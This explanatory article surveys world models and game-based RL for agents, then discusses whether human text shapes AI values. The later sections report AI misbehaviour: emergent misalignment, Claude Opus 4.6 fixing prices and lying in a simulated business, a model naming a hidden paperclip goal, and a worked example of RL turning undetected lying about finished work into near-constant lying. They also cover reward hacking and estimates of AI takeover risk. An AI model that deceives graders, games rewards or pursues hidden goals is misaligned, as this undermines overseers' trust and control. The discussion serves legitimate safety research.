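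Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation, after training Octo further on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
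| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are good for so little robot data, but people helped the robot. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, which may be why the model did better on these tasks than on grasping alone. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

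Planning with abstract representations was also much faster than planning with generated video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement. Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video, took four minutes to compare a tenth as many options and never completed a pick-and-place task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, cites follow-up research that attributes this approach's success to the combination of predicting representations instead of pixels and training on actions.

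For Meta's latest version, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 types of robot, more than 100 times the 62 hours used for V-JEPA 2. The largest model has 8 billion parameters (weights), compared with about 300 million for the earlier predictor, and its goal is given as a single photograph of the final result. Prediction error fell steadily as the team used more computing power, and models with lower error were also better at completing tasks. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The encoder still comes from passive video, but it seems that a dependable robot needs more than the 62 hours of action data that were enough for a demonstration.

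### Practising inside a world model

V-JEPA 2 searches for its next movement every time it acts. A developer can instead train a policy inside a world model, so that the finished policy can act without searching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber as the first to make this work at scale from pixels, in 2018. They trained one network to compress what the agent saw, another to forecast what it would see next, and a controller that learned from the forecasts instead of the real environment.

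The best-known systems of this kind are the Dreamer models, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020. The policy acts, the world model predicts what happens, and a reward model predicts the score. A further network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of a moment in one of these imagined sequences as

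V<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γ[(1 − λ)v(z<sub>t+1</sub>) + λV<sub>t+1</sub>]

This is the predicted reward now, r<sub>t</sub>, plus the value of what comes next, discounted by γ so that later rewards count for less. That future value combines the critic's estimate, v, with the value from continuing the imagined sequence, and λ sets the balance between them. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher values.

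Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced the newest version, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for Video PreTraining, and the agent never practised in the real game. The world model first learned to predict video from past frames and actions. The team then added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that predicted when a player would complete one of 20 tasks, such as collecting a log. Finally, the policy practised in sequences that the world model generated.

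At this last stage, Dreamer 4 sorts imagined moments by whether they turned out better or worse than the critic expected. The policy minimises

½ mean<sub>worse</sub>[log π(a | s)] − ½ mean<sub>better</sub>[log π(a | s)] + 0.3 KL(π ‖ π<sub>human</sub>)

The first two terms make actions that led to disappointing results less likely and actions that led to good ones more likely. The last is a penalty for moving away from π<sub>human</sub>, the policy as it was when it had only imitated people. (KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.)

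Hafner and colleagues also had to keep the world model from predicting success too often. If its input included the task of finding a diamond, it might predict diamonds whatever the policy did, because players who set out to find them sometimes do. They therefore hid the task from the part of the network that predicts the world. They also trained that part on an ordinary sample of play, without the extra clips of players succeeding that they used for the policy.

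In 1,000 hour-long games of the real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to imitate players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Imitation worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model, and practice inside that model improved the results further. Video PreTraining's imitation policy, trained on about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4, usually got no further than making sticks. OpenAI's RL agent found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, but it had practised in the real game for more than a million episodes. A robot can't safely practise that much in the real world, so learning from a fixed set of recordings is worth pursuing even though Dreamer 4 rarely found diamonds.

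Dreamer 4 needs few recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but included actions for only 100 hours, its world model predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 per cent as accurately as with full action data, depending on the measure. In another test, they supplied actions for the game's ordinary landscape but not for its two other dimensions, which look very different. In those dimensions, the model was still 76 to 80 per cent as accurate as with full action data. Like the results from Genie and Video PreTraining, this suggests that a network can learn most of what it needs from video alone, then use a small number of recorded actions to connect that knowledge to the controls.

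Researchers still build on the previous version, Dreamer 3. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) adapts it for agents that choose both a type of action and its details, such as whether to kick a ball and how hard. During training, the agent imagines one step of each type and compares their values, much as the robot compares two pushes. After training, it produces an action in a single pass through the network, without imagining and comparing steps.

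### What the methods copy from people

A policy that imitates recorded play learns people's habits as well as their skills. The Video PreTraining policy took items from chests in villages because players do, and it could not distinguish the habits its developers would want to keep from the rest. Baker and colleagues warn that later versions could end up "emulating inappropriate behavior", as other models trained on internet data have. The habits also depend on whose videos the developers collect. OpenAI searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", so its policy learned from people who make videos for beginners. The team suspected that its own contractors played differently.

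Unlabelled video shows what people do but seldom shows why they do it. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2, with a small extra network on top, could predict what someone in a kitchen would do a second later. Its five best guesses included the correct action about 40 per cent of the time, well ahead of earlier systems. In one clip the person was about to wash the sink, and the model also suggested turning on the water and cleaning the wall, which were both plausible. It had learned what tends to happen near a sink, which doesn't require knowing that the sink is dirty or that someone wants it clean.

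V-JEPA 2's robot recordings include failures as well as successes, and the model learns from both in the same way. It has to predict what happens when a gripper opens too early, so a recording of a dropped cup is as useful as one of a cup being put down. Training therefore gives the model no preference for careful handling. When the model plans, it chooses actions only by how closely their predicted result matches a photograph of the goal. Anything the photograph doesn't show, such as how much noise the robot makes on the way, has no effect on the choice. People can inspect the photograph, but it is less clear whether they can read the plan.

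Practice inside a world model can take a policy beyond what people do, because the policy is scored by a reward rather than by how closely it matches a recording. Dreamer 4 reached its milestones faster than policies that only imitated players. However, a reward that counts only logs does not discourage a policy from tearing down a neighbour's house, unless the designers include the house in the reward. The policy might still spare the house if it kept the habits of players who would have left it alone. It may also learn to exploit errors in the world model. Dreamer 4 limits these effects by penalizing departures from human play, with a penalty strength of 0.3 that Hafner and colleagues chose by hand. A stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to the contractors' play, including their mistakes, while a weaker one would give the reward more influence.

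## Do skills learned in games and simulators carry over?

Dreamer 4 was trained inside a model of Minecraft and then tested in Minecraft itself. Developers who train general-purpose models on games usually want the models to get better at work unrelated to the game. Several teams have tested this by training a model on games and then giving it problems in mathematics, science or customer support. Most found gains, but the clearest are on short puzzles, and there is much less evidence of gains on difficult professional work.

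### Learning from a group of attempts

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close relative of it. The model plays several times from the same starting position. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The *advantage* of attempt i, which sets the direction and size of the change, is

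A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

where r<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's score. Suppose a model plays Snake four times from the same board, and gets 1 for reaching the apple and 0 for hitting a wall. The mean score is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
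|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

If the first attempt had been the only success, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and each failure's would have been about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a bigger effect than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need games that the model wins some of the time. Dreamer 4 needed a separate network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

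*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method that gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the move. Training therefore makes a clever move in a losing game slightly less likely and a pointless remark in a winning game slightly more likely. Over thousands of games, the effect on pointless remarks should roughly cancel out because they appear in losses too, while anything that regularly helps the model win becomes more likely.

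Their version also skips the division by the standard deviation, and it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than 0.1. Even so, in one set of Snake runs with a high learning rate, the average score rose to 0.61 and then fell to almost zero.

### From Snake to geometry

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that handles images and text, on two simple games. They called the resulting model ViGaL. In their version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. The model gets a picture and a written description of a position, and has to name the best and worst next moves. In the other game, the model sees an object before and after a turn and has to say whether it turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A right answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.1. The RL method is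 related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the average of the others, so if four attempts scored 1, 0, 0 and 1, each 1 would get an advantage of about +0.67 and each 0 about −0.67.

The team generated 36,000 examples of each game and then tested the model on subjects that the games never mention.

| Tests | Before (% correct) | After (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
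| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 |

Xie and colleagues ran controls using Snake alone. Averaged over the first three rows, the original model scored 49.1 per cent and the trained one 62.3. Rewarding randomly chosen moves instead of good ones gave 49.4, so the model had to learn something about Snake to improve. Training it to imitate the correct answers from the same data lowered the score to 47.2, with large losses in mathematics and geometry. A version trained on Snake as text, without pictures, reached 59.6, which is about four-fifths of the original gain. Switching from reward to imitation made far more difference than removing the pictures.

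It is less clear whether games work better than other kinds of RL training. Other teams had trained the same Qwen model with RL on mathematics, and one of those models, MM-Eureka, scored 79.3 per cent on the arithmetic about 3D objects. Most of the improvement on that test may therefore come from practice at working through any problem in steps. Xie and colleagues also report that ViGaL beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry, but that lead depends on one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent and the original Qwen model scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the format of MM-Eureka's answers than with its geometry. MM-Eureka scored slightly higher than ViGaL on the other test.

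Some evidence suggests that particular games teach particular skills. Within one mathematics test, Snake helped most with coordinates and expressions, and the rotation game helped most with angles and lengths. ViGaL's combined score on Atari games it had never practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. But 700 of those extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to zero.

*Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), also known as Game-RL, used more games and more models. Language models helped write the code for 30 games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program then moves the player at random, records what happens and turns it into a question, such as where the player will end up after a given series of moves. This produced about 140,000 questions whose answers come from running the code. The model answers one question at a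 time rather than playing a whole game, and GRPO compares its attempts at that question.

Four open models trained this way improved by 6.34 to 11.70 points on the games they had practised, by 1.16 to 3.82 points on games they had not seen in training, and by 1.04 to 2.33 points on seven general tests of reasoning about images. The gains were smaller on tests less like the training data, as we would expect if part of the improvement is specific to each game. The best of the trained models scored only about 31 per cent on the unseen games, compared with 82 per cent for people.

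Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. With about 5,000 examples in total, a smaller model improved more on unseen games when the examples came from 20 games than from 4 or 10. Tong and colleagues also compared games with geometry and function problems. Training on 5,000 game questions raised the average on the seven general tests by 2.37 points. Training separately on 8,000 questions from each of two mathematical datasets raised it by 1.59 and 1.92 points. The game questions' lead is under a point in both cases, so another training run might change the order.

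### Games compared with mathematics and code

GlyphBench allows a more direct comparison. Creus Castanyer and colleagues turned more than 300 game tasks into grids of text characters, where a club symbol might stand for a tree and an arrow for the player. Using the same training recipe each time, they trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and short problems that a program can mark.

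The original model got 56.0 per cent right. The copy trained on code got 59.0, the one trained on mathematics 62.3 and the one trained on games 63.5. Part of this gain may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. The original model reached the limit before completing 23 per cent of its answers, and the game-trained copy only 7 per cent. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this reduction doesn't explain why the game-trained copy scored highest.

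The lead over mathematics is fragile. With a tighter limit on answer length, the mathematics copy was ahead. The comparison also favours games, because the mathematics copy saw the same 100 problems repeatedly, while each of the 100 game tasks could produce endless new boards. A fairer test would give the mathematics copy a program that generates new problems. Each condition also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs.

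There was little transfer outside Reasoning Gym. On problems from mathematics competitions, the game-trained copy scored 78.4 per cent and the original 78.6. On two sets of real software engineering tasks, one score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent and the other rose from 8.0 to 8.9, and neither change is statistically clear. The model got better at short puzzles with definite answers, including many that aren't games, but there is no sign that it got better at programming.

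We can't tell from a score what a model has learned from a game. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe with GRPO and found that they played far better than models trained by imitation. They may have learned to think ahead, or they may have learned to respond to superficial features of the prompt. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins makes this problem worse, because a trick that works in one game gets the same reward as a general method. It adds a reward for reasoning that doesn't depend on the particular game, and the resulting models improved most on competition mathematics, where GlyphBench found no improvement.

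*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compared chess models trained before RL on single best moves with models trained on whole sequences of best moves. After RL, the two groups played about equally well, but the models that had seen sequences trained more steadily, and their written reasoning matched their play better. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how much people can learn from reading their chain of thought.

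### Diplomacy and customer support

The boldest claim about transfer comes from Good Start Labs, a start-up that sells game environments for training AI. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, by its chief executive, Duffy (2026), describes training Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a strategy game about the First World War that has no dice and depends on persuasion and planning. The trained model did over 10 per cent better on other games, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also improved on Tau2, which tests agents on customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment.

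Duffy thinks the connection is that customer-support agents and Diplomacy players both have to keep track of a long conversation while the other side's requests change. That is plausible, and some academic evidence is consistent with it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite an earlier project, lmgame-Bench, in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved models' performance on planning problems and in a simulated online shop.

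To credit Diplomacy itself, though, we would need a comparison with a second copy of Qwen3-235B that had the same amount of RL on something else, such as mathematics. In the GlyphBench experiment, training on mathematics produced most of the gain that training on games did. If the same is true here, the customer-support result would be good evidence for RL in general but only weak evidence that board games help. Good Start Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer.

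### From commercial games to generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that gets the same picture as a human player and responds with keyboard and mouse commands. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, and trained it on recordings of people playing commercial games such as *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The recordings don't include the players' thoughts, so a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit some of them. SIMA 2 therefore learned to explain its actions partly from explanations that another model made up afterwards. Finally, the team trained the agent with RL, rewarding it for completing tasks that a program could check.

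Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In two games not used in training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game *ASKA*, it beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points. People new to these two games also struggled, succeeding on their first attempt at about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of the *ASKA* ones.

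NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had failed. He was open-minded but cautious about robotics, saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

The team also put SIMA 2 into photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way to places it was told to reach. It then practised there without human help. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. After practising in generated cities, it also did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. Many developers hope for this kind of loop, in which a world model supplies endless new places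 and the agent keeps improving. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the agent's own experience can also help train its next version.

The main weakness is that a Gemini model both gave the rewards and measured the improvement, so an agent might learn to produce videos that Gemini rates highly instead of learning to do the task. The team had adjusted the scoring to match human preferences on a small set of examples, which reduces this risk. The better evidence comes from the game *ASKA*, where an agent that had practised in the same way got much further when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour. The Genie tasks were also mostly about navigation. Genie 3 worlds stay consistent for only about a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, so an agent could hardly have practised long tasks in them.

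Game training also weakened other skills. SIMA 2 scored 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 20 per cent lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they are small compared with those of some robot models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation. But they occurred even though the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay to prevent them. ViGaL kept its general vision skills, but its training used RL on short questions and did not include keyboard and mouse control.

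DeepMind has not announced a SIMA 3, and *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as the current agent. It also describes a new research programme that starts in an offline copy of *EVE Online*, a space game with a player-run economy. Agents there would have to remember and plan over weeks or months.

General-purpose models have improved at games by another route. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reported that four copies of Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in October 2026 by defeating its final dragon. It took them about 27 hours, and they died 605 times. They controlled their characters by writing 2,783 short programs that used an existing software library, whereas SIMA 2 presses keys in response to pixels. They divided up the work by sending each other messages. Their skills in coding and planning carried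 over into a game, while companies like Good Start Labs are selling transfer in the opposite direction, from games to other tasks.

### Language models as practice environments

Genie generates pictures, but much of the work that developers want agents to do happens in text. A language model can stand in for that kind of environment by predicting its replies. If an agent types a command to cancel a flight, the model writes what the airline's booking system would have sent back. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines such a *language world model* with the formula

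ô<sub>t+1</sub> ~ p<sub>θ</sub>(· | d, h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

Here d is a description of the environment, h<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened so far, a<sub>t</sub> is the agent's latest action, and ô<sub>t+1</sub> is the predicted reply. The wavy line means the model draws the reply from its learned probabilities. This is a world model in the same sense as Genie, but all its inputs and outputs are text.

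Developers can get an ordinary language model to simulate an environment by showing it examples in its prompt or by training it further on records of real interactions, according to *From Word to World* (2025). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a model built to predict terminal output, the contents of an app's screen and replies from online services. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), language models produced both example conversations for agents to imitate and a simulated environment for RL, without access to the real system.

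The hard part of simulating an environment is keeping track of changes. Deleting a file may produce no visible reply, but the file must still be missing when the agent looks for it ten steps later. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models on 400 examples from 167 environments, and found that they did much worse when an action changed something than when it only looked something up. If the simulator loses track of a change, an agent could get a reward for a cancellation that never went through.

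Another method is to train agents themselves to predict what their actions will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this with RL. The agents predict the result of an action, take it in the real environment, and get a higher reward the closer the prediction was in meaning to what happened. They got no reward for completing tasks, but they became better at household chores in a text game and at customer-support conversations. The same training might help the agents that Qian and colleagues tested, which mostly failed to benefit from a perfect simulator.

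### Habits as well as skills

If games improve a model's abilities elsewhere, a developer can't assume that training on a harmless game leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A model that learned to plan further ahead in Diplomacy might also plan further ahead when someone asks it to break into a computer network. The results so far suggest these effects are modest, at least for small models, since the game-trained copy in the GlyphBench experiment was no better at software engineering. Most models in the published comparisons have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the effect could be bigger or smaller in the largest current models.

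Tendencies could carry over in the same way as skills. Duffy explains the Diplomacy result by saying that games reward particular behaviours and "they show up elsewhere", which applies to bad behaviour as much as to good. GRPO doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose a model plays a negotiation game four times and wins twice, and in both wins it planned carefully and broke a promise. Training then makes both behaviours more likely. The model may have learned to break promises in general or only in this game, and either would earn the same reward.

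I expect habits learned in a game, like skills, to carry over more when the new situation resembles the game. A customer-support conversation resembles a Diplomacy negotiation more closely than a geometry problem resembles Snake. But this is a guess, because the experiments with ViGaL, Code2Logic and GlyphBench marked answers as right or wrong, so a model could have become less honest without scoring lower. Game training might also weaken good habits without rewarding bad ones, much as SIMA 2 lost some of its mathematical ability while learning to use a keyboard. Developers could check for both effects with little extra work by testing honesty and refusal of harmful requests, as well as mathematics, before and after game training.

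## Does human text give a model human-like values?

ViGaL, SIMA 2 and the model that played Diplomacy all learned from human writing before they played a game. Some researchers think this makes models safer, because a network that learns to predict what people write also learns what people want, what they disapprove of and how a decent person talks, and later training can draw on that knowledge. An agent that starts with random weights and learns only from rewards has no such knowledge. If the argument is right, replacing text with gameplay in training could make a model more dangerous even if the games contained nothing harmful.

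Here, "human-like values" can mean only that a model tends to behave as a person with those values would, whether or not it cares about anything.

### Characters in the training data

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of the argument. To predict the next line of a story, a network needs some representation of the people in it. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, a network must keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters a network can simulate *personas*. They think post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, mostly selects and refines one persona, a helpful assistant, instead of building a new agent.

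This account explains why a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to talk about harming people in unrelated conversations. Bad behaviour that appears across many situations after training on a narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*. People who plant security holes in other people's code are more likely than most to be malicious in general, so the training makes a malicious persona more likely. When the training requests asked for insecure code, the same code was no longer a sign of malice, and the broader bad behaviour didn't appear. Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data.

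A model could also draw on the same stock of characters for good behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, expects Claude to use human concepts by default because so much of its training data is human text. A developer can then ask for honesty without defining it. Marks and colleagues also expect models that use human concepts to be easier to inspect. If a model internally represents its own deception in roughly the same way as deception by people in novels and news reports, auditors can use the many examples in those texts to help find it.

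Networks that learned chess and Go without any human games are the opposite case. They became superhuman, and any goal-seeking they developed can't have come from a human character.

### The case against reward

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that an AI could not run a company for years or found a new science by acting at random. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) He sees only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could find the right actions. It could imitate skilled people, or it could use *consequentialism*, which means having preferences about the future and searching for actions that satisfy them. RL and planning algorithms work the second way, and Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default because the search ignores anything the objective leaves out. In his example, "it's bad to lie"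 turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Systems that imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless.

Byrnes is still pessimistic about language models. As long as they rely on imitation, Byrnes expects that they will never get far beyond human knowledge and that some other kind of AI will overtake them. Developers might find a way to give them the full power of consequentialism, but Byrnes thinks this would also make them ruthless.

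A weak point in Byrnes's argument is the claim that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to pretraining. A reader objected that RL makes up a growing share of their training, and models have since solved open mathematical problems. If much of this ability comes from RL, the argument implies that current models should already be noticeably more ruthless. The evidence that they are is mixed. Marks and colleagues found that their persona account predicted behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as before, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. But they also report that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.

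The other weak point is the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness. People pursue goals too, but social instincts restrain most of them. The same reader asked whether a model could learn something like these instincts by imitation and keep it while it went on learning. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years and expected to develop new sciences, as humanity did. Something has to determine which new ideas the models keep, and Byrnes thinks it has to depend on what works. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute the influence of the original human text. This is plausible for the thought experiment, but it doesn't show how much dilution to expect from a few months of RL.

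*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a late-2024 essay about language models, accepts RL that makes a model more helpful but objects to "open-ended" RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. Open-ended RL rewards planning ahead, and it rewards any chain of thought that leads to the right answer, whether or not the words reflect the reasoning behind it. One reader disagreed, preferring a weaker network that reasons at length in words to a stronger one that reaches the same ability silently. The author replied that avoiding dangerous levels of ability should come first. Both could be right, since RL may make a particular model riskier while leaving it easier to monitor than a silent model of the same ability.

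In the discussion, the author ranks RL for achieving things in the real world as the most dangerous kind of training, followed by RL on mathematical problems and then plain text prediction. Training on simulators and wargames would probably rank between the first two, because it rewards getting things done, but in a simulated world.

### Goals written in words

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus more on the words themselves. They argue that *language agents* reduce the risk of catastrophe. A language agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in a text file that anyone can open and read. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. One of them, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking the neighbours for their votes.

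They contrast this with an RL agent trained to collect apples in a world full of monsters, where shields gave protection. When the agent was later put in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Its training had never separated the goal, collecting apples, from a useful means to it, collecting shields. A language agent's file can list apples as the goal and shields as protection against monsters.

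To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from probabilities given by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He put a 40 per cent chance on safe AGI being much harder to build than unsafe AGI, then 65 per cent on some systems seeking power, 40 per cent on this permanently disempowering humanity, and 95 per cent on that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower it roughly tenfold. Moderate changes to the individual estimates could produce most of that reduction, since halving each of the first three would cut the result by a factor of eight.

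Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on the text file really controlling what the agent does. It also leads to a different conclusion about video from Byrnes's. A network that imitated people on video would satisfy Byrnes, because it would be copying people who aren't ruthless, but its goals would be just as hard to read as an RL agent's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of a system nobody can interpret is Gato, a single network trained on text, images and games.

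### How much reward it takes

Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps the model close to where it started, as OpenAI did in Video PreTraining and Hafner and colleagues did in Dreamer 4. In the simplest version, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, log π(a) equals log π<sub>0</sub>(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant, where r(a) is the reward for action a. Therefore

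π(a) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

In words, each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Suppose a model has to report whether it finished a job, and it starts out lying 1 per cent of the time. The grader can't spot the lie, so lying earns 1 point and honesty earns 0. Training multiplies the weight on lying, initially 0.01, by e<sup>1/β</sup> and leaves the weight on honesty at 0.99. With β = 1, the weight on lying becomes about 0.027, and the model lies about 2.7 per cent of the time (0.027/(0.027 + 0.99)). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, the weight on lying becomes about 220, and the model lies about 99.6 per cent of the time.

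The strong penalty works because it would exceed the reward gained by changing the policy. Going from 1 to 99.6 per cent lying raises the average reward by almost 1 point, and the KL distance is about 4.6. The penalty for that change would be about 4.6 points at β = 1, but only about 0.46 at β = 0.1.

The same formula shows how much a good starting point is worth.

| Lying at the start | After RL, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
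|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |

An agent with no idea that honesty is preferable might start in the top row, and a model that has learned from human text might start in one of the others. The starting point makes a large difference in most columns, but the effect of the reward grows exponentially with its size. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.46 for lying cancels out a hundredfold reduction in the model's original tendency to lie.

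Real training differs from the formula in ways that can make lying less or more likely. RL can only reward answers the model gives, so a lie that comes up once in a million answers may never occur during training. But a developer who uses no penalty has effectively set β to zero. The formula also treats each choice separately, while a network that learns to lie in one situation may start lying in others.

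Reward can also favour honesty. If honesty earned the extra point, lying would fall from 1 per cent to about one in 2 million at β = 0.1. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Results improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. RL is therefore dangerous mainly when the reward favours something people don't want. This includes *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

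### Stories about hostile AI

Human text also contains manipulation, fraud and many stories in which AI turns on its creators. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about keeping a secret goal hidden, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a standard example in writing about AI catastrophe. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training had rewarded anything like this. Because of such worries, some people have proposed withholding human text from models.

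Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such material in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 500 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one good option and one bad but tempting one. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

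| Change to the data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed most material about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the data. The last column is more convincing because good behaviour carried over to situations the new documents did not cover. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, which suggests that a model needs to learn what a well-behaved AI does when it has a chance to misbehave.

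The effect survived ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unmodified model. But the model trained on stories of bad AI also ended up better than the unmodified one after post-training, which we wouldn't expect if models simply copied the AIs they read about. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also did not use RL on problems with checkable answers, which is now a standard part of training.

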